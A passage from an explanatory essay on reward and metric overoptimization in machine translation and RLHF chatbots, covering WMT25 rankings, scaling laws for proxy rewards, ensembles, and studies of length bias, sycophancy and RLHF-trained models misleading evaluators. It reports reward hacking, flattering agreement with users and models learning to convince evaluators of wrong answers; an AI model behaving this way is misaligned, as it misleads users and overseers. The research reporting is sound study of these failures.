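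Learned metrics can be more accurate than some of the people whose ratings they learn from. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that some automatic metrics agreed with professional translators' error marks better than online workers did. This is probably because training on many ratings averages out the raters' separate mistakes, though not the mistakes that most of them make.

### Three ways to optimize the metric

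Reranking is best-of-n selection with a quality-estimation metric as the scorer.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also selects from several candidates, but it uses a metric that needs a reference. Since no human reference exists for a new text, each candidate takes a turn as the reference for the others. The system picks the candidate yᵢ with the highest average score:

average score of yᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of m(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all other candidates yⱼ

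where m is the metric. If the candidates resemble what human translators would write, the winner should also score well against a human translation. The drawback is the amount of computation, because 100 candidates require 9,900 comparisons.

Suppose the source sentence is about a loan of 15,000 euros, and a system proposes four translations. The scores are invented, and the metric barely penalizes a wrong number.

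| Candidate | vs. A | vs. B | vs. C | vs. D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bank lent her 15,000 euros. | – | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.760 |
| B: The bank gave her a loan of 15,000 euros. | 0.80 | – | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.857 |
| C: The bank gave her a loan of 50,000 euros. | 0.78 | 0.97 | – | 0.79 | 0.847 |
| D: She got 15,000 euros from the bank as a loan. | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | – | 0.763 |

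Candidate B wins, as it should. But C, which has the wrong sum, beats two correct translations and would have won if the system had not produced B.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found that MBR decoding with COMET let through wrong numbers and names in real translations between English and German, because COMET was not sensitive enough to these differences. Training COMET on extra examples with deliberate mistakes did not fully solve the problem.

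Reinforcement learning trains the translation model itself on the metric. A recent version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each sampled translation's score with the average score of its group, much as Google's 2016 experiment with BLEU did.

### What people thought of the results

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to replace BLEU as a reward in *Beyond BLEU*. They trained a metric on paraphrases, rather than human ratings, to measure how similar two sentences were in meaning. They then used it in minimum risk training, the method Shen and colleagues had used with BLEU, for translation from four languages into English.

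With similarity as the only reward, nothing stopped the network from writing long sentences with repeated words, so Wieting and colleagues added a penalty for translations much longer or shorter than the reference. With this penalty, training on the new reward produced translations that scored higher than those from training on BLEU, both with human raters and on BLEU itself. They thought this was because their metric gave partial credit. If none of the candidates shares a long phrase with the reference, BLEU scores them almost the same, and the network has little to learn from.

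In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation systems with BLEURT as the reward. This raised the BLEURT score by a large margin, whereas training on a version of BLEU raised that metric only a little. Human evaluators found that the BLEURT-trained systems conveyed the meaning better and left less out. This was a clearer success than Google's experiment, in which human ratings had stayed level. In a 2022 study by Freitag and colleagues at Google, MBR decoding with BLEURT also improved human ratings significantly, even though the ordinary translations scored higher on BLEU.

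But *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exposed a serious flaw in BLEURT. The paper used minimum risk training to look for weaknesses in several metrics. Training to maximize BLEURT produced "universal" translations, which score highly regardless of the reference, so a network that outputs one can score highly without using the source text. If this failure is another extremal effect, it is compatible with Shu and colleagues' success.

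Switching to a different learned metric for the final evaluation doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag found that learned metrics overrated translations chosen by MBR decoding, even when the decoding used a different learned metric. Shared blind spots would explain this, and they are likely because the metrics are trained on similar ratings and often built on the same language models. Human raters gave higher scores to translations selected using several metrics together than to those selected using one.

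Training on a metric can still improve translations. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) introduced direct quality optimization, which uses a quality-estimation model as a proxy for human preferences. It is a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one, without a separate reward model. Translations improved according to both automatic metrics and human evaluation, including in languages left out of this training. A way of raising the score without improving the translation might work in one language but not in another, so this suggests that the model had learned something more general.

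### The 2025 competition

WMT's 2025 round compared automatic metrics with human ratings on a large scale. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) covers 60 systems, including commercial language models that the organizers added. Because there were too many for people to rate, the organizers first ranked the systems automatically and selected about 18 for each of 16 language pairs.

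For most pairs, this automatic ranking, AutoRank, averaged five scores after putting them on a common scale. Three came from MetricX, CometKiwi and XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET. The organizers got the other two by running GEMBA-ESA, a prompt for judging translations, with two language models. The best possible AutoRank is 1.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, ranked first by AutoRank for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, using a reward that overlapped heavily with AutoRank. The reward came from a larger version of XCOMET and from GEMBA run with a different language model. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned of part of this problem, noting that automatic scores might favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding.

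For most language pairs, human raters then marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). The organizers grouped systems into clusters that differed significantly from one another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top cluster for 14 of the 16 pairs, although human translators did better in four of those. Shy-hunyuan-MT reached it for three pairs.

The table compares two target languages. Each column of human scores has its own raters, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

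| System | Egyptian Arabic: AutoRank | Egyptian Arabic: human score | Czech: AutoRank | Czech: human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 87.1 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 82.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 76.7 |
| CommandA-WMT | 4.1 | 34.6 | 3.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 60.6 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 | 4.0 | 80.8 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 | 8.8 | 76.4 |
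| Human translation | – | 78.5 | – | 84.5 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT came second from English into Czech, ahead of the human translation, but scored 3.2 from English into Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents, instead of Egyptian Arabic. They thought quality-estimation metrics would probably miss this because they typically don't take the intended language as an input. GEMBA-ESA's prompt named the target language, but Shy-hunyuan-MT still took first place.

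Raters of Egyptian Arabic agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.96 between their scores on a shared set of translations. The scores may still understate how useful the output was, since many Egyptians read Standard Arabic. Raters can heavily penalize a translation for using the wrong variety or script. In Serbian, some raters marked every word of a translation as an error, apparently because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic.

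Cohere's entry, CommandA-WMT, was a version of its language model Command A that had further training on preferences and used MBR decoding and a reasoning step. People rated both versions for eight language pairs. The tuned version had a better AutoRank for all eight and a slightly higher human score for six. Its human score was 1.2 points lower from Czech to German and 39.4 points lower into Egyptian Arabic. Because several things changed at once, the comparison can't show which change caused these differences.

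### Did training on metrics cause the gap?

Kocmi and colleagues wrote only that the difference between Shy-hunyuan-MT's two rankings "may be due to" its use of metrics as a training signal. They noted that other systems had also dropped in rank after human evaluation, and at least some of these had used metrics in training or reranking. No one entered the same system with and without the metric reward, which would have been a much better test.

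The results for Maasai and Bhojpuri complicate the explanation. The organizers didn't trust learned metrics for these two languages, so they ranked systems only by chrF++, which counts matching sequences of characters and words. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked well down the list on chrF++ for translation into Bhojpuri, and human raters placed it last, with a score of 1.7. For Maasai, it ranked first on chrF++ and sixth with human raters. Overfitting to learned metrics can't directly explain a first place on chrF++. The Maasai ratings are weak evidence either way, because the human translation scored only 9.6 and raters' scores had a correlation of 0.17.

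Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good translator despite its metric training. It was the best system in the constrained category, which is limited to openly available models with no more than 20 billion parameters, and won in ten language pairs. In a separate check of 40 Serbian documents, a translation researcher found 15 translated passages without errors, of which seven came from Gemini, five from Shy-hunyuan-MT and three from human translators. The metrics correctly rated Shy-hunyuan-MT as good, but they overrated it against larger models and did not detect its collapse in Egyptian Arabic.

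AutoRank also determined which systems people evaluated. If a metric rewards the wrong variety of a language, a system that writes the right one may score too low for anyone to check it. The organizers used AutoRank to exclude about half of the systems translating into Egyptian Arabic, and could have excluded a good one. People then found the top-ranked systems almost worthless.

### Human ratings for every system

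Under the rules that WMT (2026) published for the next round, people would now rate every submitted system except obviously broken ones, and the organizers would no longer release a preliminary ranking by automatic metrics. To make this affordable, the organizers planned to choose dynamically which translations people would rate. If they received an extremely high number of entries, they could still drop the weakest unconstrained systems.

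The learned metrics' advantage over word counts has also become much less certain. In the 2025 evaluation of metrics, Lavie and colleagues found that chrF, which counts matching character sequences, and two metrics based on general language models scored individual passages better than metrics trained on human ratings did. They called the result surprising and wanted further analysis. Tests designed to expose faults also showed that automatic evaluators could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source and had a systematic gender bias.

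More recent results support the same conclusion. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, reproduces WMT's figures for eight translation directions. The first column shows how well the differences between a metric's scores for translations of the same text match the differences between people's scores. The second shows how well the metric compares whole systems.

| Metric | Individual passages | Whole systems | Average |
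|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU (a version of BLEU) | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |

XCOMET-XXL, part of Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward the year before, now matches human ratings less closely than a version of BLEU does. One possible reason is that so many teams optimize learned metrics that high scores have become less informative, as Goodhart's law would predict. Another is that the texts have changed. COMET-22 was trained on ratings collected between 2017 and 2019, and the competition now uses longer passages, more languages and far better translators. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

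Language models used as judges now agree with people better than other translation metrics do. One of them, Tencent's TransRubric, lists a translation's errors before scoring it. When it scored 651 translations ten times each, its scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points among ten human annotators. On pairs of translations of the same text, it picked the one experts preferred 59.9% of the time, while the annotators averaged 54.7%.

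Consistency is useful for comparing systems, but it can be a disadvantage in a reward. RL can learn to exploit a mistake that a judge makes every time, whereas the different mistakes of ten annotators partly cancel out. The choice of judge also matters. Tencent ran TransRubric with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model as judges, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in thinking mode got the highest average score. It came fourth when an OpenAI model was the judge, with a different prompt. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not lead on either score, so this is only weak evidence that a judge overrates its own translations.

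Developers have begun to optimize translation systems against these judges. In 2025, one such judge supplied part of Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition entry that had language models compare candidate translations in pairs and kept the one with the most votes. On the 2025 test data, this worked much better than scoring each candidate separately.

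## How far a learned reward can be optimized before quality falls

A competition like WMT rates each translation system once, after its developers have finished optimizing it. To find where optimization starts to do harm, researchers need ratings at many stages of training and for many reward models, which would take an enormous number of human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these labels by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

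### A reward model in place of people

The large model, called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters and came from an earlier OpenAI project on following written instructions. The researchers defined its score as true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or RL. They set the starting model's average gold score to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations.

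As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas described the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

where R is the gain in gold score, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the gain wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, where it still worked. The RL formula can't be exact near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

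Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For RL, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance.

The table shows the best-of-n curve for a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. These values are illustrative, not measured.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
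|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

An RL curve with a = 0.36 and b = 0.12 would peak at a similar height, 0.89, but not until d = 7.4 (55 nats), and would fall back to zero at about 400 nats.

### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave a higher peak and allowed more optimization before the fall. In RL, the same value of a fit every reward model size, and only b shrank as the model grew. The peak is very sensitive to b. Halving b in the table's example would double the highest gain to 1.6 and move the peak from 147 draws to 24 million, more than anyone would draw in practice.

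More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once barely lowered the loss on held-out comparisons, from 0.686 to 0.684, where pure guessing gives 0.693. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

When Gao and colleagues optimized a language model with 6 billion parameters, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. The larger model therefore did not seem to find the proxy's flaws any sooner. It gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with.

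That comparison covers only two sizes, and a later experiment had a different result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. The proxies were language models that compared two stories. Some wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The gold model was a judge with 32 billion parameters. With a reasoning proxy, the largest writer, at 8 billion parameters, reached its peak gold score after about 130 training steps. A writer half its size peaked at about 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at around 460. With a verdict-only proxy, larger writers did better. Raychev and colleagues counted steps here instead of KL divergence, so the two studies don't strictly conflict.

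Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to RL. The penalty didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the model converge sooner, much like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

### The missing human judges

The main weakness of these experiments is that no people judged the outputs. One of Gao and colleagues' own examples, the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows why this matters. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. The experiment was designed to detect this kind of error. But among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, which is the riddle's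 usual answer.

When one of the writers in Raychev and colleagues' study reached its highest rating from the gold judge, it was beginning 94% of its stories with the same line. The judge compared one pair of stories at a time, so it could not detect this repetition, which a person would notice after reading ten of the stories.

The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas human labelers often disagree. Because the gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family, they may make some of the same errors, which would make the proxies look safer than they are. Quality probably does rise and then fall under optimization, since Stiennon and colleagues had already found this pattern with human labelers. But the exact location of a peak doesn't establish a safe limit for a system that people will use.

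### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids a separate reward model. It takes Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the best possible model under a given reward and KL penalty, and solves it for the reward. The result is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under the trained model than under the original model, plus a constant that is the same for every output to a given prompt. Here β is the strength of the penalty. DPO puts this expression into the loss normally used to train a reward model, where the constant cancels, and trains the language model to reduce that loss.

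Overoptimization also occurred in methods without a separate proxy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had used. They trained models of three sizes with seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those written by the Reddit users. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

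Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well. GPT-4 is still a stand-in for human judges, but it came from outside the family of models in the experiment.

These models learned from a fixed set of comparisons and never from their own outputs, so they couldn't find a reward model's mistakes by trial and error, as RL does. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss that doesn't constrain the model enough. The loss depends only on how much the model favours one answer in a comparison over the other, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely. The probability they lose has to go to other texts, which nobody has compared.

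### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

If the KL limit K is smaller than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimization can still help. If K is larger, the shortage of data limits the gain, and more optimization only adds risk. On this account, developers should let K grow with log M.

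The argument treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and can't identify one better than the best of them. On average, the best of 2M normal draws lies no more than about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The returns to data therefore diminish quickly, and going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%.

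To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but was significantly worse for the two larger proxies. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to around 95%. The close fit from 600 comparisons upward also makes a threshold near 2,000 unlikely, and the one seen earlier may have been specific to that set-up.

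The evidence supports the formula better than it supports the explanation. The explanation assumes that answers are independent, in which case comparisons would not help to judge answers outside the data, yet the proxies picked out good answers to 128 new prompts. The formula also describes only the height of the peak, not how steeply quality falls after it. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers, and they list tests with human preferences and language model training as future work.

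### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Rare, enormous errors in a reward model can do more damage than ordinary noise, which only shrinks the gain from optimization. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. They proved that, with such errors, some models can reach arbitrarily high proxy scores with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no more true quality.

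As an invented example, suppose the proxy overrates one in a billion of the original model's outputs by more than 1,000 points. A model trained to produce such outputs once in every thousand attempts would raise its average proxy score by at least one point, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.013 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, such outputs would be so rare that the same change would require a divergence of about 500 nats. A KL penalty would easily prevent the change with normally distributed errors but would hardly affect it in the first case.

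Heavy tails probably don't explain Gao and colleagues' results, though. In Kwa and colleagues' theorem, quality returns to its starting level but doesn't fall below it. They also examined two public reward models and found mostly light tails. When they deliberately searched for high-scoring text, they found that a model using the best example 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. They think Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell because the proxy's errors were not independent of quality, and the outputs it overrated most tended to be bad.

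A proxy that leaves out something people value can produce this kind of dependence. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of these four values. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the values' squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, but the feed may start out strong on diversity and community wellbeing.

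| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimized | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimized | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Fully optimized | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the proxy helps, because the feed has too little of what the proxy counts. Later, each small gain in the proxy takes away a lot of what it leaves out, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits a valued feature eventually does unlimited harm. The conditions are, roughly, that increasing any feature eventually stops being worth the loss in the others, and that an omitted feature can fall low enough to cause such harm.

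The theorem applies best where improving one feature leaves less room for others. A summary with a 48-token limit is such a case, since a word used for one fact isn't available for another. A chatbot, however, could become more accurate without becoming less polite. Gao and colleagues note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy models produce curves very similar to their own.

### Ensembles of reward models

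If the proxies' errors cause quality to fall, using several proxies may be safer than using one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced Gao and colleagues' set-up with public models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. They tried averaging the five scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the proxies disagreed.

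Suppose four proxies score a bad answer at 0.5 and a fifth mistakenly scores it at 4. The bad answer averages 1.2, so ranking by average score places it above a good answer that all five score at 1. Ranking by lowest score places the good answer first, because the bad answer's lowest score is 0.5.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles produced final gold scores about 30% higher than single proxies did, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Gold scores under single proxies had already peaked and begun to fall by then, so drawing fewer answers would have achieved some of the same improvement. With the noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious methods did not.

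In RL, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three separate output layers performed about as well as three whole models, so the method doesn't have to use a lot of compute.

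An ensemble is no protection against an error that all its members make, such as overrating long answers.

### Fresh labels

Another remedy is to repeat the steps of RLHF with new comparisons of the current model's outputs. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

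For the illustrative RL curve above, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from 0.89 to 2.1. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and the calculation can't hold for very many rounds because log k grows without limit. A fair test would keep the total number of comparisons the same, since extra data helps on its own.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in theory. In their model, regularly revising the proxy guarantees improvement if the system changes slowly and doesn't waste resources, and if people know which features matter most at each stage. The last condition is hard to meet. Even with fresh labels, Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer kept copying, because the labelers preferred copied sentences.

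### Stopping early

Stopping training at the right time requires no new reward model, and Raychev and colleagues' results suggest how much it could help. From their best point in training to the end, the story writers lost an average of 60 Elo points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the best version to the final one in about 59% of comparisons in the first case and 68% in the second. The true losses are probably a little smaller, because the highest of nearly 50 noisy ratings is partly luck.

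Too strong a constraint on optimization can also reduce quality. When Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty with a verdict-only judge, the weakest penalty gave the highest peak rating, 1,122 Elo points, while the strongest peaked below 400.

Developers can't tell from the proxy score when to stop optimizing, because it usually keeps rising after quality starts to fall. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is also an unreliable guide. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only judges of the same size, but in seven of eight pairings their writers reached a lower peak gold score. One reasoning judge became less useful when further training raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%. The comparison between the two kinds of judge is imperfect because the researchers trained them by different methods and the gold model was itself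 a verdict-only judge. When a different model judged 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those by the verdict-only judges' writers 42 times, which is no better than chance.

So developers need separate ratings, preferably from people, at several points during training. They may not need many, because on both of Gao and colleagues' curves, stopping at any distance d between 0.5 and 1.5 times the ideal one keeps at least 75% of the maximum gain, whatever the values of a and b.

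## Chatbots trained and ranked on user approval

People can check a summary or a translation against its source, but no single standard covers everything they ask of a chatbot, such as recipes, poems, computer code and advice about a quarrel. Most developers have therefore used RLHF to optimize for people's approval.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback to produce the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking was an efficient way to collect data for the reward model, because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons.

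The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They chose InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt also included examples of how to follow instructions. InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. The researchers who worked on Reddit summaries could not afford such a comparison.

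InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% versus 41% of the time) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original group, so the model hadn't just learned the original group's preferences. But neither group had written the customers' prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors may have misjudged what customers wanted.

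### Two ways approval can mislead

Approval training can go wrong when the reward model gives high scores to answers that people would not approve of. Such errors produce the overoptimization curves in the previous section. It can also go wrong when people approve of an answer that doesn't serve them, much as they click on posts they later regret reading.

These two problems need different remedies. More comparisons and larger reward models reduce errors in predicting what users will approve of, but they don't correct users' approval of bad answers. They could even make that problem worse by teaching the chatbot more precisely which answers mislead people.

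### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and automatically generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They grouped the answers by length and compared rewards before and after RL within each group. Any gain that disappeared in this comparison was due to length.

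Another experiment used RL without a reward model. The reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer scores 0.64 and a 156-token answer scores 1, regardless of content.

| Data | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length as the only reward |
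|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the model before RL. Rewarding length alone did about as well as rewarding predicted approval, which suggests that the reward models had learned little of use beyond a preference for length.

Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and they may themselves overrate long answers. But that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the model had to add content to make its answers longer.

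Reward models seem to favor longer answers mostly because they mispredict which answers are preferred. In all three data sets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, but the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training pairs by length eliminated this correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

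### Confident answers

Raters can also err by favoring a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of online workers to rate 900 texts for overall quality and another group to mark errors in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

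In a second experiment, with 1,500 texts, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in authoritative texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the workers thought there were more.

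Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68. This doesn't prove bias, because good answers may sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although the researchers knew what they were looking for. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

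### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

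To find out whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 recorded how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

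Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage. Because people favored both honesty and flattery, it is hard to predict which will increase under optimization. When the researchers used the reward model for Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy declined. But during Claude 2's RL training, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often.

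Sharma and colleagues also compared people's preferences with the reward model's, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a short correction and had a model write both a correction with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception. The reward model preferred the agreeable answer to the short correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeable answer 45% of the time.

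People also usually chose the explained correction but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so the reward model's mistakes were partly copies of human ones. The experiment may understate the problem, because the raters had no stake in the misconception, whereas a real user who holds it has a reason to enjoy being told that it is true. But the raters also had no internet access, and with it they could probably have avoided some of their mistakes.

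### Learning to convince the evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, which the researchers could check with an average of 34 automatic tests each.

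For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, and a task-specific one on people's judgments of similar arguments. Because there wasn't enough human data on programs, they watched how people checked them. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest official tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

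The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They judged outputs for 250 questions or problems in each task without knowing whether the model had been through RLHF. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before and after RLHF |
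|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
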